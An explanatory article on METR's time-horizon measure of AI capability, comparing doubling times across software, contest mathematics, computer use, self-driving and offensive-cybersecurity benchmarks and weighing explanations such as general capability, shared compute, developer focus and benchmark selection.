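# Whether similar doubling times across domains show one general trend in AI capability

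## Time horizons, doubling times and the competing explanations

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure for software work in March 2025 and reported that the longest horizon among available systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It later found broadly similar doubling times for other kinds of work, such as contest mathematics and operating a computer through its screen, although the horizons themselves were very different.

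It is not settled why the rates are similar. AI systems may have one general capability that improves across all domains together, or separate skills may improve at similar rates because they depend on the same growing supply of computing power. Developers may be working on many kinds of task in parallel, or the similarity may come from the choice of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Each explanation leads to a different forecast for work that AI still does badly.

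### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take people a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and one of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a trading simulation by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip. To set a human baseline, the researchers timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours.

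A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers had to estimate. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, so Kwa and colleagues are less confident in the lengths of the longest tasks.

Next, each AI model attempts each of the same tasks about eight times, inside a program that lets it run commands and see their output. Code scores the result. If a task has a continuous score, such as the speed of a program, a threshold based on human performance converts it to a pass or a fail.

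The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human task length and h is the model's time horizon. The left side is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When t equals h, the right side is zero, so p is 50%. The slope, β, is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles.

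METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for METR's software tasks. For a model with a one-hour horizon, a two-hour task is one doubling longer, so the log-odds of success are −0.6 and the chance of success is about 35%. The chance is 23% for a four-hour task and 65% for a half-hour task. If β were 2, the same model would succeed on only 12% of two-hour tasks. If β were close to zero, task length would barely affect success and the horizon would mean very little.

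The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of about 1.39. At a β of 0.6, the 80% point is 2.3 doublings below the 50% point, so the model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. This agrees with the data from Kwa and colleagues, in which 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

METR fitted a separate slope, β, for each model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) prefer one β for all models, which METR had also tried, because it predicts results on unseen tasks better. With a shared slope, every model has the same curve, shifted left or right, so the horizon fully describes how models differ on these tasks, as far as the formula holds.

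METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses several common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the system works on its own; the system usually finishes much faster. The person is assumed to be new to the project, like a freelance contractor, rather than an employee who knows the code. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

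### The doubling time

A horizon describes one model. To find a trend, Kwa and colleagues took the 12 models released between 2019 and 2025 that were at or near the front of the field at the time, and plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth. If the vertical axis is log₂ of the horizon, the slope is the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time in years is one divided by the slope. Their slope is about 1.76, which gives a doubling time of 207 days, or roughly seven months. At that rate, the horizon grows 3.4-fold each year.

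The endpoints alone give a similar doubling time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from early 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled between 11 and 12 times in a little over six years.

Kwa and colleagues resampled their task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and got a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time. The horizon of any single model is much less certain. Tasks that take humans equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises the horizons of all models together. This shifts the whole trend line up but barely changes its slope. The 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

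The exponential trend is an empirical finding. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the logistic curves are fitted without using release dates, so that step doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially. It is less clear what a doubling means. When they estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, they found that it hardly rises for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

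The estimated doubling time was initially seven months but has since changed. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or longer, up from 14. On the new suite, the doubling time was 196 days for 2019–2025 but 131 days for the period since 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses both figures as its starting data. Kwa and colleagues had already suspected an acceleration from 2024 but had too few models to be sure. By May 2026 the best models had reached the upper limit of what the suite could measure, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November.

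### Level and rate of growth

A horizon's length and its growth rate are separate facts. Two domains (kinds of work, each with its own tasks) can share a doubling time even if one has a horizon of two hours and the other about a minute. Their trends would then be parallel lines on the logarithmic plot.

Parallel lines mean that one domain trails the other by a fixed delay. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, so if both domains double every 207 days, the lagging one reaches any given horizon about 3.8 years after the other. If instead the leading domain doubles every seven months and the lagging one every fourteen, the ratio between their horizons doubles every fourteen months.

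Forecasts are far more sensitive to the doubling time than to the current time horizon. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, OpenAI's model of late 2024, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one month of working time (167 hours) was about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at a doubling time of 218 days. If they had overestimated o1's horizon by a factor of two, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

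The level of the time horizon also depends on whose time one counts. In a small test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers. A horizon measured in maintainer time would be shorter by a similar factor. The doubling time would be unchanged only if that factor were the same for short and long tasks. The doubling time also depends on the slope, β, because a given gain in log-odds produces fewer doublings of the horizon when the slope is steep.

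The software study itself also shows roughly parallel trends. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 features each had, such as unclear scoring, scarce resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks than length alone would predict. Yet on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. This supports only a limited conclusion, because the average task had 3.2 of the features and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have at least nine.

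### Four explanations for similar rates

The first possible explanation is that one general capability determines performance in all the domains. Each model has a certain amount of this capability, and each domain's difficulty sets the level of its time horizon. If so, a model that is ahead of its contemporaries in software should also be ahead in mathematics and computer use. Testing this requires comparing models released at about the same date, because any two quantities that rise over the same six years will correlate, whatever the cause. If the general capability starts to grow faster, horizons in all domains should start to grow faster at the same time. A domain that nobody has benchmarked should have a doubling time similar to those already measured, though the level of its horizon would be unknown.

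This argument has a gap, because a single general capability would not by itself produce equal doubling times. A given gain in that capability might double the time horizon in software and quadruple it in mathematics, in which case the doubling time in mathematics would be half that in software. Equal doubling times also require that a given gain multiplies the horizon by about the same factor in every domain, and that needs its own explanation.

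Shared inputs could produce similar doubling times without any general capability. Kwa and colleagues cite a figure that training compute for the leading language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and 2025, and better algorithms made each unit of compute more effective. If mathematics and software are separate skills that both respond to these inputs, they will improve together as the inputs grow. Models released on the same date but trained with different amounts of compute would still differ in all domains, much as they would under a general capability. Among models with equal inputs, however, a lead in one domain would be little evidence of a lead in others. Rates of improvement should change together when the supply of an input changes. Kwa and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and the automation of AI research to speed it up.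 Domains without a benchmark should improve to the extent that more compute and better algorithms help with them, which may be hardly at all for some kinds of work.

Similar doubling times could also arise because developers are working hard on several domains at once, with similar budgets and methods. Much of that work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. This is cheap when a computer can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or a program that must pass tests. METR observes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, and so are easy targets for this kind of training.

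On this account, models of the same date should have uneven profiles that follow their developers' priorities, so one might lead in code and another in mathematics. Rates could change one domain at a time, rising when developers turn to a domain and falling when the easy gains run out. A new training method that works on every checkable task would still speed up all of those domains together, so a common acceleration does not rule this account out. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the fast growth since 2024 may be either the start of a quicker trend or a one-time gain from training models to act over many steps. Progress in unmeasured domains would depend on whether a computer can check the work. A neglected but checkable domain could catch up quickly once a developer took an interest, whereas choosing a research direction, an example in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot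 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), could trail for a long time.

The remaining explanation is that the similarity comes from the measurements rather than the AI systems. People tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress, and METR considers it plausible that this biased its own sample towards fast-moving domains. The commentator Naam similarly complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work. The way horizons are fitted can also make domains look more alike. Many public benchmarks report only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon h and β, so for those METR assumed the value of β from software tasks and solved for h.

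If selection and fitting fully explain the similar doubling times, almost any pattern is possible among models of the same date, because the explanation concerns the choice of tasks and formula. Measured rates should change when researchers replace a benchmark, revise the human times or re-estimate β, even if the models stay the same. There would be no reason to expect the underlying rates to speed up or slow down together. Capability should also improve more slowly, on average, in domains that nobody has benchmarked than in the measured ones, and in some it may not improve at all.

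These explanations can all be true at once. More compute, the shared input, may improve performance across domains by raising one general capability. Reinforcement learning on mathematics may improve reasoning in law or biology, so that effort on checkable tasks produces general progress. Selection can exaggerate a real similarity. A finding can therefore decide between two of the explanations without testing a third. For example, if models of the same date and with equal compute ranked in the same order in every domain, that would be evidence for a general capability and against separate skills. It would not be evidence against selection, because people chose which domains to compare.

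## How similar the measured rates are

The main evidence that different domains improve at similar rates is a July 2025 study by METR. METR found that horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months, and that computer use was improving at a comparable rate from a much lower level. Self-driving horizons were doubling more slowly, about every 20 months. Whether these rates count as similar depends on how precise they are and which years they cover.

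### METR's cross-domain study

METR used nine existing benchmarks for this study and ran almost no new tests. It chose benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and for which many leading AI systems already had public scores. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. MATH contains contest problems, and Mock AIME imitates a three-hour, 15-question American contest for strong high-school students. LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems. In OSWorld, an AI system operates a desktop computer from screenshots, while in WebArena it works on websites and can read each page's code. METR also used records of real journeys with FSD, Tesla's driver-assistance software.

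The human times are mostly much rougher than those for METR's own software tasks. For MATH, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he used roughly how long similar problems had taken him when preparing for job interviews: 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. For Mock AIME, he divided the exam's three hours among its 15 questions, assuming the longest takes five times as long as the shortest.

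METR increased its time estimates for some tasks to account for human failures. It divided the average time people spent on a task by their success rate, which estimates the total time people would spend if they attempted the task one after another until somebody solved it. A ten-minute problem that half of people solve therefore counts as 20 minutes. METR made this adjustment for OSWorld, MATH and Mock AIME but not for its own software tasks, where many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to AI. Its software horizons may therefore look somewhat short by comparison.

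Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models under standard conditions on GPQA Diamond and Mock AIME. Many of the other scores came from public leaderboards, where developers connect their models to different supporting software, so those scores may not be comparable.

METR then fitted the same kind of logistic curve as before, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. For benchmarks with only overall scores, it had to assume the curve's slope. When it tested this assumption on its own software tasks, the horizons were usually within 25% of the originals and always within a factor of two.

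For each benchmark, METR fitted a line of connected straight segments to the logarithms of the horizons of only those models that set a new record. It then measured the doubling time over the period in which this line rose from near the length of the benchmark's shortest tasks to near the length of its longest.

The table below shows the results for 2025. The horizon for self-driving comes from *Cross-domain time horizon*, a preliminary version of the study.

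| Domain and benchmark | Time horizon | Doubling time | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (METR's own tasks) | About 100 minutes | About 4 months | Timed professionals for most tasks, estimates for the rest |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Within a group range of 50 to 200+ minutes | Within a group range of 2 to 6 months | Average of two experts' times for each question |
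| Contest mathematics (MATH) | Same group range | Same group range | One person, 28 questions |
| Contest mathematics (Mock AIME) | Same group range | About 3 months | Estimates based on the exam's time limit |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | Same group range | Same group range | One person's approximate times for easy, medium and hard problems |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | Roughly 1 to 2.5 minutes | Similar to the group | Lengths of human demonstrations, adjusted for a 72% success rate |
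| Web use (WebArena) | Roughly 1 to 2.5 minutes | Similar to the group | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Self-driving (Tesla FSD) | Roughly similar to software | About 20 months | Distances converted to times at assumed speeds |

The figures for computer use and web use follow from METR's estimate that horizons in these domains were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning. These figures fit the raw scores on OSWorld. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that people take a median of about 112 seconds on OSWorld tasks and that the best systems at the time scored a little over 40%. A system that fails slightly more than half of such tasks should have a horizon of around two minutes or less.

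METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the mathematics, science and software group. This agrees with the other figures, since a 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months each. Part of the gap may come from poor mouse control. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the system had planned the right steps. That explanation works less well for WebArena, where the system doesn't have to rely on an image of the page.

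METR found exponential or slightly faster growth in all these domains. But its sample covered few domains with short horizons and almost none of the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### Self-driving and video

Self-driving needed a different calculation because cars aren't scored on a list of tasks. METR counted an hour of driving as success on a one-hour task if the software never handed control back to the driver, which is called a disengagement. METR took the average distance between disengagements from a website that collects reports from Tesla drivers, and converted it to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If disengagements occur at a constant rate and are k minutes apart on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This equals 50% when t is k ×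 ln 2, or about 0.69k, so METR used that as the horizon.

The result was about 0.6 doublings a year, or one about every 20 months. In the preliminary version, the horizon rose sixfold in three years, or one doubling every 14 months. Both rates are well below those of the other domains, but self-driving as a whole may be improving at a different rate. The other series follow the best system available at each date, while this one follows Tesla, and METR thinks a rival company, Waymo, is probably far ahead. METR couldn't use Waymo because it doesn't publish the necessary data. Tesla's drivers may also switch the software on only where they expect it to work. And Tesla's system isn't one of the language models behind the other trends, so its slow progress is only weak evidence that a single language model's skills improve at different rates.

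METR left video understanding out of the main comparison because longer videos were barely harder for AI. On Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for those of 30 to 60 minutes. If the typical lengths in these groups are one minute and 42 minutes, the log-odds of success fall by only about 0.14 each time video length doubles. METR excluded benchmarks on which this slope was below 0.25 for more than half the models. With such a shallow slope, the horizon lies far outside the data. METR extrapolated a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes for Gemini, although no video in the benchmark is longer than an hour.

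The relationship is weak because a viewer can skip to the relevant part of a video, so a question about an hour of film may take no more steps than one about a minute of it. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a real effect, METR ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks the segments needed for each answer. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. METR concluded that a percentage score would be more informative than a horizon for this kind of work.

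### Later measurements

The most detailed later data on software come from Time Horizon 1.1, METR's revised task suite of January 2026. For models released since 2024, the horizon doubled every 89 days on the new suite, compared with 109 days on the old one. For models released since 2023, it doubled every 131 days on the new suite (95% interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 days on the old one (129 to 211).

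The change in trend between the two suites came mainly from the tasks. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR believes the added tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, so the two trends are based on somewhat different models. The doubling time since 2019 didn't change, but METR had to reuse its old estimates for the models from before 2023. These figures predate March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure.

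Several groups have applied the method to offensive cybersecurity (finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, estimated in November 2025 that horizons on its cyber tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, as it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The new estimate covers the period since late 2024 and uses an 80% success rate. AISI doesn't give a starting date for the eight-month trend, so some of the drop may come from measuring a more recent period.

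AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Leaving out any one model gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model determines the trend. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, scored well above the trend. AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a faster one, partly because only six of its tasks take eight hours or more and both models solved nearly all of those.

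Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured AI's offensive cyber capabilities using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The time horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026. That is 8.5 doublings in seven years, or about one every ten months, which agrees with the 9.8-month figure.

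The horizons themselves depend heavily on the tasks. An earlier study, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), found a doubling time of about five months and a horizon of only six minutes for the best models of July 2025. Reaching three hours by early 2026 would require almost five doublings in about seven months, far faster than either trend, so most of the gap must come from differences in tasks, human times and testing conditions. Peters later acknowledged in *Extending cyber task horizons* that the human times had relied heavily on AI assistance and that all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions.

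OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success rates on the company's research tasks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI didn't convert these figures into a time horizon, but the logistic formula allows a rough conversion. The log-odds of success rose by 1.05 on the shorter tasks and 1.28 on the longer ones. If log-odds fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, which is close to the difference between the two groups, the horizon doubled about every 3.3 to 4 months.

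That is close to METR's rate for benchmark tasks. But the calculation assumes that the mix of work stayed the same, and success rates varied across tasks, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of infrastructure code. Naam looks instead at the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks and finds that it grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

### Doubling times as yearly growth

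Doubling times make differences between domains look smaller than they are, because halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor. If the doubling time is T months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. A doubling time of two months means 64-fold yearly growth, four months means eightfold and seven months means 3.3-fold. Tesla's doubling time of 20 months means only 1.5-fold growth.

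METR's range of doubling times for software and reasoning, two to six months, corresponds to growth of between 4-fold and 64-fold a year. If two domains started with the same time horizon but were at opposite ends of this range, their horizons would differ 16-fold after one year and 256-fold after two. These rates are therefore too different to treat as similar in a forecast several years ahead.

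Yet in 2025 the horizons in this group were mostly within a factor of about four of each other. If the differences in growth rate were real, the faster domains must recently have been far behind. A reader of *Cross-domain time horizon* noticed this pattern in the preliminary chart, where domains with shorter horizons at the start had mostly grown faster. This would mean that lagging domains were catching up rather than growing at the same rate with a fixed delay.

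Measurement error could also explain most of the spread. METR (2026) puts the uncertainty in a model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, which is one doubling. Suppose a benchmark has one year of data and a true doubling time of four months, so the horizon doubles three times. If the last model's measured horizon is twice or half its true value, the data will show four doublings or two, and the measured doubling time will be three months or six. The original software series covers six years and 11 or 12 doublings, so the same error would change its doubling time by only about a tenth.

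This calculation overstates the problem in one respect, because some errors affect all models on a benchmark alike and don't change the trend. But the human times for most of the other benchmarks are much less reliable than METR's. The revisions to the mathematics estimate give an idea of the possible error. The preliminary estimate was that horizons on contest mathematics had risen about 50-fold in a year, a doubling time of 2.1 months. After METR obtained results for individual questions and adjusted for human failures, the revised doubling time was about three months, or 16-fold growth a year.

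The software rate is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the doubling time. Every version also used METR's existing tasks. The change of task suite in Time Horizon 1.1 had a larger effect, cutting the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

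The mathematics, science and software rates are consistent with a common doubling time of about four months, but they are too imprecise to establish one. The doubling time in one of these domains could be twice that in another, and the data might not show it. Tesla's rate is too slow for this imprecision to explain the difference.

### Unequal time windows

The series also cover different years, which alone can make equal rates look different. Suppose horizons in two domains both doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every four months after that. A benchmark in one domain with data from 2019 to mid-2025 would show an average doubling time of six months, while a benchmark in the other with data only from 2024 would show four months.

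METR's cross-domain method makes differences between the measured rates likely. It measures each rate over the period in which AI systems progress from a benchmark's shortest tasks to its longest. That period comes later for harder benchmarks, when progress in general may have been faster.

Missing models can distort the rate too. When METR compared two sets of scores on AIME questions, the set without models from early 2024 showed faster growth. METR's LiveCodeBench data start with Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. METR thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus would have scored much higher, and a higher starting point would have made growth look slower.

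Software and cybersecurity are the easiest domains to compare over the same years. The first two rows of this table use METR's Time Horizon 1.1 and the Lyptus results. The last row uses AISI's cyber tasks and AISI's calculation from METR's software data.

| Period | Software | Offensive cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 6.4 months (3.6-fold a year) | 9.8 months (2.3-fold a year) |
| Since 2024 | 2.9 months (17-fold a year) | 5.7 months (4.3-fold a year) |
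| Since late 2024, at 80% success | 4.2 months (7.2-fold a year) | 4.7 months (5.9-fold a year) |

Progress sped up in both domains, and the measured doubling time depends about as much on the period as on the domain. Cybersecurity had the longer doubling time in all three comparisons, but the difference ranges from a factor of two to almost nothing. In the last row, the software figure lies within the range that AISI got for cybersecurity by leaving out one model at a time, so the two rates are statistically hard to tell apart.

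The estimates in the software column also vary. METR's January 2026 data give a doubling time of 2.9 months since 2024, while AISI got 4.2 months from METR's results for models from o1-preview, released in September 2024, onward. The two calculations use different starting dates, success rates and models, and METR corrected its fitting mistake between them. Any rate over such a short period depends on few models. *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that METR's original estimate of faster growth in 2024 used only six.

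Limits on computing effort may explain part of cybersecurity's slower growth. Lyptus allowed two million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per task for its main results. When it allowed ten million, the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, equal to ten months of progress at a doubling time of 5.7 months. AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens and found that recent models benefit most from larger limits, so a fixed limit makes the trend look slower. METR, by contrast, gave models enough computing effort on its software tasks for their performance to level off. The two domains also partly overlap, because METR's software suite includes some cybersecurity tasks.

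Contest mathematics and software improved at about the same rate over roughly the same period. The doubling time was about three months for contest mathematics and 109 days, or 3.6 months, for software since 2024 on METR's old suite. Even software's average rate since 2019, which includes the slower early years, is about three times Tesla's, so the years covered don't explain Tesla's slow progress.

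METR measured the remaining benchmarks over different periods. It had no LiveCodeBench scores from before 2024, so that series can't show whether competitive programming went through the same earlier, slower period as software did.

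## How the scale of human time sets the doubling time

A doubling time depends on both how fast AI systems are getting better at a fixed set of tasks and how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer. Two domains can therefore have the same doubling time when AI is improving faster in one of them, or different doubling times when AI is improving equally fast in both.

### From success rates to doublings

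The relationship follows from the logistic curve. Take a task that lasts t minutes for a person, and two models released a year apart with horizons h₁ and h₂. The log-odds of success are β × (log₂ h₁ − log₂ t) for the older model and β × (log₂ h₂ − log₂ t) for the newer one. The task length cancels out of the difference:

gain in log-odds = β × log₂(h₂ / h₁)

The logarithm on the right is the number of times the horizon doubled during the year. Dividing both sides by β gives

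doublings per year = yearly gain in log-odds ÷ β

and the doubling time in months is 12 × β divided by the yearly gain.

Suppose the log-odds rise by 1.8 in a year, enough to raise the chance of success on a task from 20% to 60%. If the slope β is 0.6, the horizon doubles three times a year, or every four months. These are roughly the figures for METR's software tasks. If β is 1.2, the horizon doubles 1.5 times a year, or every eight months. AI has improved by the same amount in both cases, but each doubling of task length adds twice as much difficulty when β is 1.2.

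| Slope (β) | Doubling time if log-odds rise by 1.8 a year | Doubling time if log-odds rise by 3.6 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 months | 0.8 months |
| 0.6 | 4 months | 2 months |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 4 months |

A domain with a β of 1.2 and a yearly gain of 3.6 has the same four-month doubling time as a domain with a β of 0.6 and a yearly gain of 1.8, even though AI is improving twice as fast in the first domain.

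The formula assumes that β is the same for the older and newer models. If newer models had flatter curves, they would gain more on long tasks than on short ones, and their 80% horizons would grow more slowly than their 50% horizons. In METR's original software data, both horizons grew at almost the same rate, so a constant β is a fair approximation there.

Kwa and colleagues adapted their method from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty from the same answers. Ability scores estimated this way have no natural unit. Kwa and colleagues instead fixed each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of its human time, which lets them express ability in minutes. However, any distortion in the human times also distorts the doubling time.

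A low β doesn't always mean a short doubling time. Tasks that take people equally long can vary widely in difficulty for AI. When they do, average success falls only gradually as tasks get longer, which lowers β. It also rises only gradually as models improve, which lowers the yearly gain by about the same factor, so the doubling time hardly changes.

METR set a minimum slope of 0.25 because task length sometimes has little to do with difficulty, as with video. At that slope, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure only 1.28-fold. With a slope of 0.05, a gain of 1.8 a year would produce 36 doublings, or one every ten days, which would be meaningless as a measure of progress. METR found a similar problem with SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, when it looked at prices instead of times. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship to what a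 job paid, so a "task value horizon" would also be meaningless.

The exclusion rule is reasonable, but it makes the remaining doubling times more alike because it removes the benchmarks most likely to have extreme doubling times.

### When METR had to assume the slope

For benchmarks that publish only overall scores, METR used the β of 0.6 from software, because an overall score doesn't show how success varies with task length. A score of 60% could come from a model that succeeds on nearly all the short tasks and fails nearly all the long ones, or from one that succeeds about 60% of the time at every length.

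With the slope fixed, METR searched for the horizon, h, that reproduces the real score. For each trial value of h, the logistic curve gives a predicted success rate for each task length in the benchmark, and the average of these rates is the predicted score. The program raises h if the predicted score is below the real one and lowers h if it is above. The predicted score always rises with h, so the search ends at a single value.

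The effect of the assumption depends on how much task lengths vary. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person ten minutes and a model succeeds on 80% of them (log-odds of 1.39). With a β of 0.6, the model's horizon is 2.3 doublings above ten minutes, or about 50 minutes. With a β of 1.2, it is 1.2 doublings above, or about 22 minutes. If AI started at 20% on the same benchmark, its horizon would have grown 25-fold with a β of 0.6 and fivefold with a β of 1.2.

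When a benchmark's tasks vary widely in length, a model's score depends mostly on its horizon and only a little on the slope, β. If the lengths are spread evenly over ten doublings, a score of 70% puts the horizon 2.3 doublings above the middle of the range with a β of 0.6, and 2.0 with a β of 1.2. METR's software tasks range from a second to many hours, so they were an easy test of the shortcut, and it isn't surprising that it came close to the full method there.

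For LiveCodeBench, the competitive programming benchmark, METR had separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems, so it could estimate β directly and found it was much higher than 0.6. When METR ignored this estimate and used the shortcut, horizons appeared to grow faster. OpenAI's o4-mini had high overall scores, which the shortcut converted into much longer horizons when they were in fact only somewhat longer.

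METR reports that growth also looked faster with the shortcut on GPQA, the science questions. It attributes this to a lower β among the strongest models, but by the formula a lower β should make growth look slower with the shortcut. If the real curve is flatter than METR assumed, a high score implies a longer horizon than the shortcut estimates. METR also calls the LiveCodeBench result "the opposite" of the GPQA one but describes both as steeper, so it may have misstated one of the directions. The two GPQA series also used scores from different sources, which could have changed the trend. On AIME, METR attributes the faster growth to the missing early-2024 models, not to the slope.

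Of these checks, only LiveCodeBench clearly isolates the effect of the slope, and there the assumption made growth look faster than it was. This matters most for computer use, the main example of a domain with very short horizons but a similar doubling time. METR had no results for individual tasks on OSWorld or WebArena, so that doubling time depends on a slope taken from software. If β for computer use were 1.2 and the tasks were all of similar length, the true doubling time would be about twice the estimate. METR's list of follow-up experiments puts first getting task-level results for these benchmarks and MATH, because they could change the measured growth rates.

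### Errors in the human times

If every human time in a benchmark is too short by the same factor, all the horizons are too short by that factor, but the doubling time is still correct. The doubling time is wrong only if the error factor varies with task length. Underestimating human times only for short tasks exaggerates the difference in length between short and long tasks, so models appear to go through more doublings as they improve, and the measured doubling time is too short. Underestimating them only for long tasks makes the measured doubling time too long.

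For example, Kwa's rough times for LiveCodeBench are 8 minutes for an easy problem and 40 minutes for a hard one, a difference of 2.3 doublings. Suppose these times give a doubling time of four months. If easy problems really take 4 minutes, the difference is 3.3 doublings, and the same AI systems with the same scores give a doubling time of 2.8 months. If easy problems take 16 minutes, the difference is only 1.3 doublings and the doubling time rises to seven months.

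METR wasn't confident in these times and looked at what would make the slope on LiveCodeBench equal the slope on its software tasks. Hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones, rather than five times. METR considers a 40-fold ratio unlikely and suspects that hard problems are harder in ways other than length. A 40-fold ratio is 5.3 doublings and a fivefold ratio is 2.3, so the measured slope on LiveCodeBench must be about 2.3 times the software slope, or roughly 1.4.

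If the times are right, AI is improving faster at competitive programming than at software, despite similar doubling times. With a β of 1.4, even a six-month doubling time, the longest in METR's range, means the log-odds rise by 2.8 a year, compared with about 1.8 for software.

An even clearer case within software is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source programs. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models released in 2024. Most of this difference probably comes from the human times. Contractors had sorted the SWE-bench problems into four groups by how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues converted each group to a single time by taking the geometric mean of its limits, so every problem in the easiest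 group counted as taking 3.9 minutes.

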